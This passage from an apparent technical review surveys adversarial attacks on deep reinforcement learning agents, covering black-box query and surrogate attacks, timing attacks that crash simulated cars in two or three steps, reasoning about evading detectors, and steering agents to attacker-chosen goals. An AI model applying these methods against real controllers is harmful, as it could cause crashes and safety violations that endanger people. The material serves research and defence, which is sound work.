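where $h$ is a small step and $e_i$ changes only input $i$. This takes two queries per input, which makes 14,112 for one 84 by 84 image. An Atari agent with 67 milliseconds per decision would have to answer each query in less than five microseconds.

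Xiao, Peng and colleagues (2019), in *Characterizing Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning*, reduced the number of queries by using the tendency of large gradients to cluster in parts of an image. Their method tests a random set of pixels, keeps those with large gradients, tests their neighbours and repeats. Ten rounds took about 1,230 queries per image and 100 rounds about 6,000. On the driving simulator TORCS, with budgets of 0.05 and 0.1, this method did about as much damage as the full gradient estimate. The full estimate and an imitator trained on the victim's Q-values both did more damage than surrogates trained separately in the simulator. Xiao and colleagues still classify both query methods as too slow for real-time use unless the attacker computes one perturbation in advance and reuses it. Such a perturbation did nearly as much damage when computed from estimated gradients as from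 exact ones.

Query methods are slow mainly when the observations are images. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training*, a 2024 survey, reports that common ones need hundreds to thousands of queries per perturbation. But *Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning based Energy Management Systems* (2020) calls the query burden insignificant for a controller that reads only a few sensors. The walker, with 17 inputs, would need 34 queries.

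Qu, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Minimalistic Attacks*, avoided gradients altogether and searched for a few pixels to change. Their score for a candidate perturbation is

$$\max_{j\ne o}\pi(j\mid s+\delta)-\pi(o\mid s+\delta),$$

where $o$ is the action the victim would normally take. A positive score means that the victim's choice has changed. The search starts with ten random candidates, keeps the best fifth, then combines and mutates candidates to make new ones. It stops when the score turns positive or after 400 evaluations.

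Qu and colleagues attacked agents trained with four algorithms in six Atari games. In Breakout, changing one pixel per attacked screen cut the return of all four agents by more than half. In Qbert, changing two pixels cut a DQN agent's return from 10,000 to zero. In most games, changing four pixels was enough to defeat the agents almost completely. The attack sets each chosen pixel to any one of the 256 brightness levels, so rounding doesn't undo it. The search for these changes ran much faster when it started from the solution for the previous attacked screen, which sometimes worked again without further search.

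These methods need the victim's action probabilities or Q-values, because the chosen action alone changes too rarely to guide the search. The attacker must also query the victim on hundreds of candidate observations before the victim acts on the real one. On a working robot, this would probably require a separate copy of the controller. The later SA-RL method also works without the victim's gradients, but it trains an attacker network through repeated episodes with the victim.

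### An attack on safe robot controllers from recordings

Fan and colleagues attack controllers trained to earn reward while keeping a separate safety cost low. This cost usually rises by one at each step where the robot breaks a safety rule, and the attacker tries to raise the total over an episode. The attacker doesn't know the rules and has only 20 recordings of safe operation and a simulator, which also supplies task rewards.

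From these the attacker builds three models. A dynamics model $f$ learns from the recordings to predict the next observation from the current observation and action. A constraint model $\hat c$ learns to recognise behaviour unlike that in the recordings. To obtain examples of such behaviour, the attacker lets a new agent act in the simulator for 6,000 steps and trains $\hat c$ to output −1 for observations $o'$ from the recordings and +1 for the new agent's observations, by minimising

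$$\frac{1}{2B}\Big[\sum_{\text{recorded } o'}(\hat c(o')+1)^2+\sum_{\text{agent's } o'}(\hat c(o')-1)^2\Big],$$

where $B$ is the number of observations from each source. The agent then trains to earn task reward while avoiding observations that $\hat c$ scores highly. After two rounds of this, the agent becomes the surrogate policy $\hat\pi$.

During the attack, the three models work as a chain. At each step the attacker looks for

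$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\epsilon}\ \hat c\big(f(s_t,\hat\pi(s_t+\delta))\big).$$

The surrogate chooses an action from the perturbed observation, the dynamics model predicts the result of taking that action from the true observation, and the constraint model scores that result. PGD updates the perturbation using the gradient through all three models. The victim receives only the final perturbed observation, so the attacker sends it no extra queries.

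The tests covered four car and drone tasks in Bullet-Safety-Gym and one road in the driving simulator MetaDrive. In the two Circle tasks, a violation means crossing a side boundary. In the two Run tasks, it means leaving a corridor or going too fast, and in MetaDrive it means driving faster than 10 km/h. The table gives the average number of violating steps per episode.

| Environment | Budgets | No attack | Smallest budget | Largest budget |
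|---|---|---|---|---|
| CarCircle | 0.05 to 0.20 | 1.14 | 80.60 | 124.80 |
| CarRun | 0.05 to 0.20 | 0.10 | 1.88 | 256.62 |
| DroneCircle | 0.01 to 0.05 | 0.16 | 27.18 | 54.82 |
| DroneRun | 0.05 to 0.20 | 0.00 | 8.68 | 256.14 |
| MetaDrive | 0.003 to 0.007 | 0.01 | 7.73 | 11.93 |

The car and drone episodes last at most 300 steps, so at the largest budget both Run victims broke a rule on at least 85 per cent of steps, and the CarCircle victim did so on at least 41 per cent. Violation totals can understate the harm because a crash ends the episode and stops the count. In DroneCircle, as the budget rose from 0.01 to 0.20, the violation rate rose from 9.2 to 26.4 per cent of steps, and the share of episodes that ended early rose from 4 to 94 per cent. In MetaDrive, the return barely changed under attack, so an operator who watched only the return would have missed the speeding.

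Another version of this attack uses the same constraint model but takes gradients through the victim's policy. Comparing the two shows how much less effective the attack is without the victim's weights. At a budget of 0.10, the average numbers of violating steps were as follows.

| Attack | CarCircle | CarRun | DroneCircle | DroneRun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 39.1 | 34.0 | 11.7 | 128.8 |
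| Surrogate's gradients | 96.8 | 58.5 | 43.2 | 65.6 |
| Victim's gradients | 100.7 | 70.2 | 68.8 | 267.1 |

The loss ranges from 4 per cent in CarCircle to 75 per cent in DroneRun, where the surrogate attack did less harm than noise. The attack beat random perturbations in 12 of the 15 combinations of environment and budget. In seven of those 12, it also beat attacks that use the victim's own critics.

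The attacker can also use recordings of a policy other than the victim. Fan and colleagues tested this in 33 further conditions, and the median damage was 1.03 times that achieved with the victim's own recordings. The attack looked less dependable in this wider test, however, beating noise in 25 of the 33 conditions with another policy's recordings and in 19 with the victim's own. In CarRun, where violations are rare, the attacker could not recover a useful constraint from the victims' own recordings.

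Fan and colleagues then attacked a small wheeled robot on an indoor track. At a budget of 0.1, the robot left the track in 17 of 19 runs, compared with none of five under noise and none of 20 without an attack. When the attacker had the victim's gradients, the robot left the track in all five runs. The attacker changed the 130 numbers that the robot's software computes from the camera image and motion sensors, not the camera image, so the attack requires access to the perception software.

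Of the defences tested, training on attacked observations gave inconsistent protection. Penalising the policy for reacting to small observation changes worked better. The best version cut violations in CarCircle from 96.8 to 0.8 at a budget of 0.10, though an attacker with the victim's gradients still caused 7.5. Such training also made the controllers less capable, reducing the return without any attack in DroneRun from 1,137 to 553.

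### What the attacker still needs

| Route | Needed from the victim | Simulator needed | Loss against a white-box attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surrogate trained on the task (Huang and colleagues) | Nothing | Yes | Larger if the algorithm differs, small for 1-norm attacks |
| Imitator (Inkawhich and colleagues) | Observations and actions | No | Not measured, but close to a surrogate trained in the game |
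| Next-screen predictor (Inkawhich and colleagues) | Observations | No | Not measured, but usually weaker than the imitator |
| Sequence model (Zhao and colleagues) | 500 recorded episodes | No | Not measured, but hardly better than noise at lowering return |
| Gradient estimates (Xiao and colleagues) | Over 1,000 answers per image | No | Mainly time |
| Recordings and constraint model (Fan and colleagues) | 20 episodes from any safe policy for the task | Yes | 4 to 75 per cent at a budget of 0.10 |

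All of these routes still require the attacker to read and replace the live observation at every step, unless the attacker computes the perturbation in advance. The attacker also has to know the input format. Methods that need a simulator need one that matches the real task, and Fan and colleagues did not test what happens when the dynamics differ.

*Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2025) relaxes the need to read observations when attacking teams of agents. Its attacks exploit the fact that teammates must agree about their situation. In one, a network learns to predict each agent's observation from its teammates' observations, and the attacker chooses perturbations that make these predictions fail. As few as 1,000 recorded steps can be enough for this attack, and it matched or beat an imitation-based attack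 in several of the 22 tasks tested. In the other, the attacker reads nothing and adds a fixed pattern of $+\epsilon$ and $-\epsilon$ to each agent's observation. The patterns are orthogonal ($\delta_i^\top\delta_j=0$ for any two agents), so each agent's observation shifts in an unrelated direction. This attacker needs to know only the number of agents and the size and range of their observations, but must still be able to alter those observations while the agents are running.

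## From 2017: attacking only at the steps that matter

The first Atari attacks mostly perturbed every observation in an episode. Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017), in *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, argued that much of this effort is wasted. In their Pong example, a perturbation at step 25, while the ball is far from the paddle, does not affect the score. At step 84 the ball is close, and a perturbation that switches the agent's choice from up to down makes it miss. They wanted an attacker to find such moments automatically, mainly because they expected attacking fewer steps to be harder to detect.

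### Which steps to attack

Let $b_t$ be 1 if the attacker perturbs the observation at step $t$ and 0 if not. For an episode of $L$ steps and a limit of $\Gamma$ attacked steps, the attacker's problem is

$$\min_{b_1,\dots,b_L,\;\delta_1,\dots,\delta_L}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{L} r_t\Big]\quad\text{where the victim sees } s_t+b_t\delta_t,\qquad b_t\in\{0,1\},\qquad \sum_{t=1}^{L} b_t\le\Gamma .$$

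This is a mixed-integer programme, which combines yes-or-no choices with continuous ones and is hard to solve in general. There are about $2.6\times10^{23}$ ways to pick 10 steps out of 1,000. To compare them, the attacker would have to play out each combination in the game, with its own perturbations. A recording of normal play isn't enough, because the first wrong action changes every later screen.

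Lin and colleagues therefore used a shortcut, the strategically timed attack, which treats the agent's own preferences as a sign of how much the next action matters. The attacker computes the gap between the most and least preferred actions,

$$c(s_t)=\max_a \pi(a\mid s_t)-\min_a \pi(a\mid s_t),$$

and attacks whenever it reaches a threshold $\beta$. At those steps they used the Carlini-Wagner attack to make the least preferred action win, and kept the change to each pixel below 0.007, or just under two brightness steps.

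For a DQN, they used a softmax of the Q-values, as Huang and colleagues had, but with a temperature $T$ that controls how strongly it favours the best action: $\pi(a\mid s)=e^{Q(s,a)/T}/\sum_k e^{Q(s,k)/T}$. Suppose three actions have Q-values of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.8. At $T=1$ the probabilities are 0.37, 0.33 and 0.30, and the gap is about 0.07. At $T=0.1$ they are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and the gap is about 0.58. With a threshold of 0.5, the attacker would attack only at $T=0.1$, although the agent and the situation are the same.

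The threshold therefore has no meaning without the temperature. It also depends on the scale of a game's rewards, because multiplying all Q-values by ten has the same effect as dividing $T$ by ten. Lin and colleagues set $T$ to 1 throughout. Using the difference between the highest and lowest Q-value instead, here 0.2, would remove the need for a temperature. This difference estimates how much return the agent loses by taking the worst action once and playing well afterwards.

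They tested the attack on DQN and A3C agents in Ms. Pacman, Pong, Seaquest, Qbert and Chopper Command. On average, attacking 25 per cent of the steps lowered the return as much as attacking all of them. This supports the idea that not every step matters, but it is weaker evidence that the preference gap picks out the steps that do, because they did not report results for attacking a random quarter of the steps. The attacker can't set $\Gamma$ directly. It sets $\beta$, and the number of attacked steps depends on how often the gap exceeds $\beta$.

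Duplicate actions, such as the two "up" actions among Pong's six, distort the gap as well. If an agent is certain that it should move up but divides its probability equally between the two, the gap is only 0.5, and an attacker with a higher threshold never strikes. Qu and colleagues used entropy instead, which takes all the probabilities into account:

$$\zeta_t=-\frac{1}{\log m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\pi(a_i\mid s_t)\log\pi(a_i\mid s_t).$$

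With $m$ actions, $\zeta_t$ is 1 when the agent has no preference and close to 0 when it is nearly certain of one action. The attacker attacks when $\zeta_t$ is low. In the example with two "up" actions, $\zeta_t$ is 0.39, so duplicate actions affect this measure too.

### Using the critic, and reusing a perturbation

Kos and Song's attacker perturbs the screen only when the critic's estimate of future return, computed on the clean screen, exceeds 1.4, so that it disrupts the agent when a reward is close. Against their A3C agent in Pong, using FGSM with a budget of 0.001, this attack was very effective with about 120 perturbations per episode. Perturbing every tenth frame did much less harm, with about 125 perturbations per episode.

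This comparison includes the control that was missing from the 25 per cent result, but the two schedules also space their perturbations differently. The critic's estimate probably stays high for several frames at a time, so the value-guided attack would perturb consecutive frames, while the evenly spaced attack leaves nine clean frames after each perturbed one. An agent in Pong can often correct a single wrong move before the ball arrives, so part of the advantage may come from clustering the perturbations. A test with randomly placed clusters would have separated the effect of clustering from that of choosing high-value frames.

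A high value also doesn't mean that the next action matters. If the agent has just hit a ball that its opponent can't reach, the critic's estimate should be high, but no perturbation can take the point away. The estimate may be low when the agent is about to lose a point, although one good move would save it. In terms of return, the damage from forcing action $a$ once is

$$V(s)-Q(s,a),$$

where $Q(s,a)$ is the Q-value of the forced action and $V(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$, the only one of the two that an actor-critic agent's critic estimates.

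Kos and Song also tried computing a new perturbation only every tenth frame and adding the same one to the frames in between. This attack worked as well as computing a fresh perturbation for every frame. Consecutive screens in Pong are nearly the same, so the gradient probably changes little from one to the next. Against an Atari agent, the attacker still alters just as many observations but has about 670 milliseconds to compute each perturbation instead of 67, which makes slower methods practical.

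Xiao and colleagues took reuse further on the driving simulator TORCS. They computed one perturbation from the top 20 per cent of the frames in an episode's opening phase and applied it to every later frame. The attack worked reasonably well for at least one length of the opening phase, but this is a weak guarantee because an attacker would have to know the right length beforehand.

### Predicting the damage

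Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Stealthy and Efficient Adversarial Attacks against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, objected that the preference gap concerns only the current step. Their critical point attack predicts what would follow. The attacker first trains a network to predict the next state from the current state and action. At each step it considers every sequence of $N$ actions it could force on the victim, lets the victim's policy choose any remaining actions, and predicts the state $M$ steps ahead. It compares this state $s'_{t+M}$ with the state $s_{t+M}$ that would follow without an attack:

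$$\text{DAM}=\big|\,D(s'_{t+M})-D(s_{t+M})\,\big| .$$

$D$ measures danger, and the attacker has to define it for each task. In TORCS it is the car's distance from the centre of the road. In Pong it is the distance between the paddle and the ball, multiplied by the probability that the ball is heading for the agent's edge. If the danger awareness metric (DAM) exceeds a threshold, the attacker uses the Carlini-Wagner attack to force the agent to take the actions one by one.

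In Pong and Breakout, attacking as few as two steps could make the paddle miss the ball. The strategically timed attack needed six in Pong and five in Breakout. These counts appear to be for one missed ball, so they are not directly comparable with Kos and Song's 120 perturbations, which cover a whole episode. A full game of Pong has at least 21 points, so Kos and Song's attack used at most six perturbations per point, about the same as the strategically timed attack.

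The difference was much larger in TORCS. One attacked step was enough to cause a crash or loss of control, while the strategically timed attack needed about 80 steps, or 20 per cent of an episode. Sun, Zhang and colleagues made this comparison on an A3C agent with seven steering positions, because the preference gap doesn't exist for continuous actions.

They also found out why the gap did so badly. It was largest on a straight stretch of road, from about step 65 to step 95, where the agent earned a lot of reward by driving fast. A wrong turn of the wheel does little harm there because the car has time to recover. The critical point attack instead targeted the approach to a corner, between steps 105 and 135, where the car was already unstable. The gap measures how strongly the agent prefers one action to another, but an attacker also needs to know whether the agent can recover from a wrong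 action. In Pong, strong preferences usually coincide with moments when a mistake can't be undone, because a missed ball is final, so both metrics picked out similar moments.

The prediction has its own weaknesses. In TORCS, it was right about which moments were critical 81.5 per cent of the time. The number of sequences to test also grows quickly with each added step. The attacker tried 200 steering angles for a single step, and two steps would have required 40,000 combinations. Because the formula takes the absolute value, it also gives a high score to an attack that would push an off-centre car back to the middle of the road, though this hardly matters for a victim that drives well.

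### Learning when to attack

The second method in the same paper, the antagonist attack, replaces the hand-written danger measure with a second agent. At each step, this antagonist sees the state and outputs a number $p_t$ and a target action. If $p_t$ exceeds 0.5 and the antagonist has attacks left, the attacker perturbs the observation to make the victim take that action. The antagonist's reward is the negative of the victim's, so it learns by trial and error when an attack most reduces the victim's reward over the rest of the episode.

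It needed three steps per life in Pong and Breakout, one more than the critical point attack. On MuJoCo robots trained with PPO, one attacked step was enough to significantly reduce the return of the one-legged Hopper, three for the walker and five for HalfCheetah. A two-legged robot that loses its balance can't easily recover, so it makes sense that a few wrong torques at a bad moment are enough. These counts may be low partly because the Carlini-Wagner attack lets each perturbation be as large as necessary.

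Qiaoben, Zhou and colleagues (2021) studied the timing of attacks on continuous-control agents in *Strategically-Timed State-Observation Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*. Their Tentative Frame Attack uses a fixed method to compute perturbations and learns only which steps to attack, by interacting with the victim. They report that it did more damage than attacking at every step.

This result is possible because the perturbations came from a fixed method that wasn't optimal. At some steps such a method may push the victim towards a better action than the one it would have taken, and a learned schedule can skip those steps. An optimal attack on every step would be at least as strong as any timed attack, because it could use a perturbation of zero wherever the timed attack does nothing. *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Observations in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) similarly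 criticizes most early attacks, timed or not, for ignoring how the environment responds, which may cause them to miss the worst action.

### Two or three steps before a crash

Since 2024, most of the work on learning when to attack has concerned simulated driving. *Less is More* (Fan, Lei and colleagues, 2024) attacks a policy driving a car that turns left across traffic at a junction without lights, in episodes of at most 30 steps. The policy observes the car's motion and that of the six nearest vehicles, and it controls only the car's acceleration. The attacker, trained with PPO, receives the same observation, along with the acceleration the policy has chosen and the number of attacks remaining. It decides whether to attack and which acceleration to push the policy towards.

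The attacker's reward is 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise. The victim's reward depends largely on speed, so an attacker that minimised it might learn to slow the car down. During training, an episode also ends as soon as the attacker has used up its attacks, so that steps without an attack don't fill the training data. The table gives results over 100 test episodes for a victim trained with PPO and attacked with FGSM perturbations.

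| Attack | Attacked steps per episode | Episodes with a collision |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 10% |
| Every step, random target action | 25.8 | 46% |
| Every step, learned target action | 17.4 | 98% |
| Learned timing and target action | 2.5 | 96% |
| Learned timing, action overwritten directly | 1.6 | 100% |

The timed attack was nearly as effective as the constant one while attacking a seventh as many steps. It doesn't seem to have crashed the car any sooner, since the victim's average return was about 15 under both attacks. It just didn't start until the car reached the dangerous part of the turn. The row with the random target shows that attacking many steps can't make up for choosing the target at random. Fan, Lei and colleagues call the attack black-box, but FGSM needs gradients, so the attacker would need either the victim's weights or a surrogate.

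A strict limit on the number of attacks makes the attacker hard to train, because it has few chances to attack and rarely sees a collision. Fan, Lei and Chang (2025), in *Sharpening the Spear*, therefore started from recordings of successful attacks. They trained an imitator on these recordings and penalised the new attacker for departing from it, then relaxed the penalty as the attacker improved. With at most four attacks and a budget of 0.05, this method raised the collision rate by more than 10 per cent compared with training from scratch.

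The imitator's own results show how much the necessary number of steps depends on the task:

| Limit on attacked steps | Budget | Collisions, left turn | Collisions, merging onto a main road |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.05 | 51% | 16% |
| 7 | 0.05 | 67% | 53% |
| 4 | 0.10 | 69% | 8% |
| 7 | 0.10 | 83% | 46% |

In the left turn, a larger budget per step could replace extra steps, but in merging only attacking more steps helped. This suggests that "about three steps" is specific to one junction. The figures don't prove that merging is safer, because an imitator may fail where a better attacker would succeed.

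Wei, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Threats, Focused Defense*, trained a driving agent to withstand such attacks. With at most five attacked steps and a perturbation budget of 0.03, the success rate of an ordinary PPO agent fell from 100 to 18 per cent. To train the robust agent, they stored attacked and ordinary steps separately and drew half of each training batch from the attacked ones, which would otherwise be too rare to learn from. They also penalised the agent for changing its action when the observation was perturbed. The robust agent succeeded in 96 per cent of attacked episodes at budgets of 0.03 and 0.05, but in only 61 per cent at 0.07. It drove more slowly even without an attack, at 11.0 metres per second compared with 12.8 for a standard agent trained with the same underlying algorithm.

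### Agents with memory

The policies discussed so far react to the current observation or the last few screens. Other agents keep a running summary of everything they have observed. *CIVA* (2026), an attack on agents that learn a model of their environment from images, assumes that this summary smooths out pixel noise in single frames. If so, an attacker who perturbs only one frame may achieve little.

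On the other hand, a perturbation that does get into the summary can affect later decisions even if every later observation is clean. Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *ARB4WM*, attacked four such agents on 20 simulated control tasks, perturbing either every frame, half the episode or one frame at regular intervals. Early and frequent perturbations were especially harmful. The best time to attack may therefore be well before the agent's action matters. *ANNIE* (2025) applies a similar idea to robots that follow written instructions. Its adaptive attack perturbs more frames at the start of a movement, to set its direction, and fewer as the movement nears its end.

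### Whether fewer steps are harder to detect

Lin and colleagues; Sun, Zhang and colleagues; and Fan, Lei and colleagues present their attacks as stealthy because they touch few steps, but none tested them against a detector. Fan, Lei and colleagues also assume that fewer attacked steps make an attack stealthier in their measure of "attack efficiency", which is the collision rate multiplied by $e^{-0.05n}$ for $n$ attacked steps. On this measure, the timed attack in the first driving table scores 0.85 and the constant one 0.41. The difference comes almost entirely from the 0.05 in the exponent, which they chose themselves.

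Whether the assumption holds depends on how good the detector is. If a detector checks each observation separately and recognises a perturbed one with probability $q$, it raises at least one alarm in $n$ attacked steps with probability $1-(1-q)^n$. For $q=0.1$, this is 83 per cent for 17 steps and 27 per cent for three, so timing helps a great deal. For $q=0.9$, it is 99.9 per cent even for three steps. Even a poor detector would probably notice an attack on a quarter of the steps. In a Pong game of 1,250 steps, this attack perturbs more than 300 screens, and a detector with $q=0.01$ would catch at least one of them 96 per cent of the time.

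A detector can also compare successive observations, and here an isolated perturbation may be easier to notice than a constant one. If the attacker adds the same $\delta$ to two frames in a row, it disappears from their difference:

$$(s_{t+1}+\delta)-(s_t+\delta)=s_{t+1}-s_t .$$

A single perturbed frame produces two sudden jumps, one when the perturbation appears and one when it vanishes. Kos and Song's reused perturbation would be harder for a detector of such jumps to catch than a well-timed single one, except at the frames where the attacker replaces it. *CIVA* defines stealth partly as coherence over time and criticises attacks that compute each frame's perturbation separately because they produce flicker. Researchers later tested false observations against statistical detectors, but they focused mainly on plausibility rather than timing.

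Timing the attack has a clearer advantage after a detector raises an alarm, because it leaves less time to respond. In the left-turn experiment, attacking every step perturbs about 17 observations before the crash, so an early alarm leaves time to brake. The timed attack perturbs only two or three, and by the time the detector notices them, the car may already be in the path of oncoming traffic.

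## From 2017: steering an agent to a chosen state or behaviour

Some attackers want to make the victim behave in a specific way rather than minimise its return. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Behavior Manipulation* (Yamabe, Fukuchi and Sakuma, 2024) gives the example of an attacker who makes a self-driving car slow down at one particular crossing to cause a traffic jam. Such an attack may barely change the victim's return, or even raise it. In one of the paper's experiments, the victims were simulated robots that had learned to move at a deliberately moderate speed. The attack made the one-legged Hopper run so fast that its average return rose from 1,405 to 3,198, which would count as a failure if the attack were measured by lost return.

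Steering an agent is usually harder than making it fail. A single wrong move at a critical moment loses a point in Pong, but an attacker who wants the ball to hit a certain spot has to make the agent play a particular series of moves. Lin and colleagues made the first attempt in the same 2017 paper that introduced the timed attack.

### The enchanting attack

The attacker picks a target state $s_g$ and tries to bring the agent there from its current state in $H$ steps. Lin and colleagues call this the enchanting attack and split it into two problems. The attacker first plans as if it controlled the agent directly, then perturbs the observation so that the agent carries out the plan.

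Planning requires a forecast of where each sequence of actions would lead. For this the attacker trains a video prediction network $M$ on recordings of the game. Given the current screen and a list of actions, it outputs the screen to expect at the end:

$$\hat s_{t+H}=M(s_t,\,a_t,\dots,a_{t+H-1}).$$

The network models the game and needs no information about the victim. But the attacker can't try every sequence, since Pong's six actions allow about $10^{31}$ sequences of 40 steps. It searches by repeated sampling, with a procedure called the cross-entropy method:

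1. Draw 2,000 sequences at random, using a separate probability distribution over actions for each position in the sequence.
2. Predict the final screen for each sequence and rank the sequences by the Euclidean distance between that screen and $s_g$.
3. Keep the best 400 and refit the distributions to them, so that the new probability of an action at a given position is its share among the 400.
4. Repeat for five rounds, then take the sequence that ends closest to the target.

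The attacker now runs the Carlini-Wagner attack with the first planned action as its target and shows the agent the perturbed screen. After the agent acts and the game returns a new screen, the attacker discards the rest of the plan and makes a new one from there. Replanning lets the attacker recover when the agent didn't take the planned action or the forecast was wrong, but it takes a lot of computation. If the network predicts every frame in between, five rounds at a horizon of 40 steps require 400,000 predicted frames for a single decision, so this attack needs an emulator that can pause.

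Lin and colleagues chose their targets at random to avoid picking convenient ones. They let the agent play, saved the game, and took $H$ random actions. The resulting screen became the target, so they knew some sequence of actions could reach it. Then they restored the saved game and attacked. They repeated this from ten starting points spread over an episode, for nine horizons ($H$) from 1 to 120 steps, with DQN and A3C agents in five games. At horizons below 40 steps, the attack succeeded more than 70 per cent of the time in Ms. Pacman, Pong and Qbert.

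The attack did worse in Seaquest and Chopper Command, where several enemies appear at random. Nothing on the screen indicates where the next enemy will appear, so the prediction network can at best output a compromise between the possible screens. The planner then ranks its 2,000 action sequences using predictions that won't come true. The perturbations may still have made the agent take the planned actions in these games, but the plans were poor.

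### What counted as reaching the target

An attack counted as a success if the distance between the final screen and the target, divided by the image resolution, was at most 1. Lin and colleagues don't say which pixel scale they used, which determines how strict this threshold is. On the 0 to 1 scale of the agent's inputs, two 84 by 84 screens can be at most 84 apart, so every attack would succeed whether the distance is divided by the 84 pixels of one side or by all 7,056. That cannot have been the scale used, because some attacks in Seaquest failed.

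Pixel brightness presumably ranged from 0 to 255. If the divisor was 84, the tolerance is so strict that a single pixel off by 85 levels would exceed it. If it was 7,056, two screens could differ by about 84 levels at every pixel and still match, and any two Pong screens would match because most of the picture never changes. The 70 per cent could therefore refer to near-identical screens or to vaguely similar ones.

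The paper also does not report how often an agent would have ended within the tolerance without an attack. At a horizon of one step, the target is only one action away from the starting screen, so this could happen often. Measuring distance over the whole image also gives little weight to small objects, even those that decide the game, such as the ball in Pong.

### Imposing a different reward

Tretschk, Oh and Fritz (2018), in *Sequential Attacks on Agents for Long-Term Adversarial Goals*, replaced the target state with a reward the attacker chooses, which can specify a lasting goal as well as a state to reach. Their example is a delivery vehicle that takes its goods to the attacker's property.

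They put a second network $g_\theta$ in front of a DQN victim. It reads the four stacked screens and outputs a perturbation, and the two networks together form a new Q-network, $Q_\phi(s+g_\theta(s),a)$. Tretschk and colleagues trained this combination with ordinary Q-learning on the attacker's reward $r^A$, but froze the victim's weights $\phi$ and adjusted only $\theta$:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\big(r^A_t+\gamma\max_{a}Q_\phi(s_{t+1}+g_{\theta'}(s_{t+1}),a)-Q_\phi(s_t+g_\theta(s_t),a_t)\big)^2\Big],$$

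where $\gamma$ discounts later rewards and $\theta'$ is an older copy of $\theta$ that keeps training stable. The perturbations thus learn to turn the victim's estimates of its own return into estimates of the attacker's. Training requires gradients through the victim and access to the game. Afterwards, each perturbation takes a single pass through $g_\theta$, with no planning.

The test attacked eight Pong agents, three from a public collection and five that the group had trained. The attacker earned a point whenever the ball hit the middle fifth of the opponent's edge of the screen, wherever the opponent's paddle was. Without an attack, each agent hit this zone by accident about 100 times in 40,000 frames. Under attack, the agents hit it as often as agents trained from scratch to aim for it.

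The perturbation budget was a 2-norm of 2.8 over the 28,224 inputs. Spread evenly, that is about 0.017 per input, or four brightness steps, which is visible but wouldn't bother a human player. Larger budgets made the results more erratic, perhaps because training became unstable.

The comparison attack used a separate agent trained on the attacker's reward to pick each action, and FGSM to force it. On the five victims the group had trained itself, FGSM forced the chosen action 86 to 95 per cent of the time, and the attack did about as well as the trained network. On the three public victims, FGSM succeeded 49 to 61 per cent of the time, and the attack did clearly worse than the trained network. The public victims had trained for 200 million frames instead of 80 million and with a different exploration schedule, which may have made them harder to redirect with a single gradient step.

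Pong is a favourable case for this attack, though, because the victims could already hit the ball, which is the skill needed both to win and to aim for the middle.

### One mask for each action

Hussenot and colleagues wanted an attack that can make a victim follow any other policy and needs almost no computation while the agent runs. CopyCAT prepares one fixed pattern, or mask, for each action. The attacker watches the victim play, collects 10,000 screens, and looks for the mask $\delta_a$ that makes action $a$ most likely on average:

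$$\max_{\lVert\delta_a\rVert_\infty<\epsilon}\ \mathbb{E}_{o_t}\big[\log\pi\big(a\mid f(o_t+\delta_a,\,o_{1:t-1})\big)\big].$$

Here $o_t$ is the newest screen and $f$ stacks it with earlier ones, which the attacker does not change. A further penalty keeps the mask's 2-norm small. During the attack, the target policy selects an action from the true screen, and the attacker adds that action's mask to the victim's input.

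Hussenot and colleagues attacked DQN agents in Space Invaders, HERO and Air Raid to make them copy an agent trained with Rainbow, which scores higher in all three games. They used the return to check whether the attack worked, because a victim that copies the Rainbow agent should score as high as it does. With a perturbation budget of at least 0.04, about ten brightness steps, the victims took the Rainbow agent's action more than 99 per cent of the time and reached its return.

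At a smaller budget, they matched about 85 per cent of the target's actions but never reached its return. At 15 decisions a second, 85 per cent agreement leaves about two wrong actions every second, compared with one every seven seconds at 99 per cent. Counting forced actions can therefore greatly overstate an attacker's control.

Precomputed masks need little computation during an attack, but *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* describes them as less effective than perturbations made for each observation. That should be true when they are compared with a thorough search at every step, but it was not true in comparison with single-step FGSM, which never exceeded about 75 per cent in Space Invaders. The masks were computed over many gradient steps, which seems to have outweighed the disadvantage of using the same mask for every screen.

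Hussenot and colleagues could also make untrained DQN networks with random weights follow Rainbow, in which case the skill came entirely from the target policy. In a preliminary test without the victim's weights, they computed 100 candidate masks per action on four other DQN agents and queried the victim to find the best. This worked in Air Raid, though less well. The method needs a small set of discrete actions, which rules out robots with continuous torques.

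### Goals written as logical formulas

Some goals are hard to express as a reward or a single state, such as making a taxi pick up its passenger but never deliver them. *Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies via Model Checking* (Gross, Simão and colleagues, 2022) expresses such goals in a temporal logic, a formal language with operators such as "eventually", "always" and "until". It then uses a model checker, a program that computes the exact probability that a system satisfies a formula.

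The method requires a model of the environment with all its states and transition probabilities. The policy fixes an action for every state, so the only randomness left is in the transitions, and the checker can compute the probability $P(\varphi)$ that the formula $\varphi$ comes true. It repeats the calculation with FGSM applied to a single input, such as the fuel gauge. The difference between the two probabilities is that input's property impact, and the attacker falsifies the input with the largest impact.

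FGSM tries only one perturbation per state, so the checker can also compute the effect of the best attack on that input. For each state, it collects every action that some permitted perturbation would cause, then selects from these the actions that make $\varphi$ most likely overall. The table shows how much three attacks raised the probability of the attacker's goal against DQN agents in small simulated tasks with whole-number inputs.

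| Attacker's goal | Falsified input and budget | FGSM on all inputs | FGSM on one input | Best attack on that input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi drives around forever with its second passenger | "done" flag, 1 | 0.00 | 0.19 | 0.44 |
| Taxi drives around forever without a second passenger | "done" flag, 1 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Taxi runs out of fuel | fuel gauge, 2 | 0.00 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| Trader goes bankrupt | selling price, 1 | 0.00 | 0.08 | 0.81 |
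| Vehicle hits an obstacle | obstacle's position, 1 | 0.87 | 0.46 | 0.86 |
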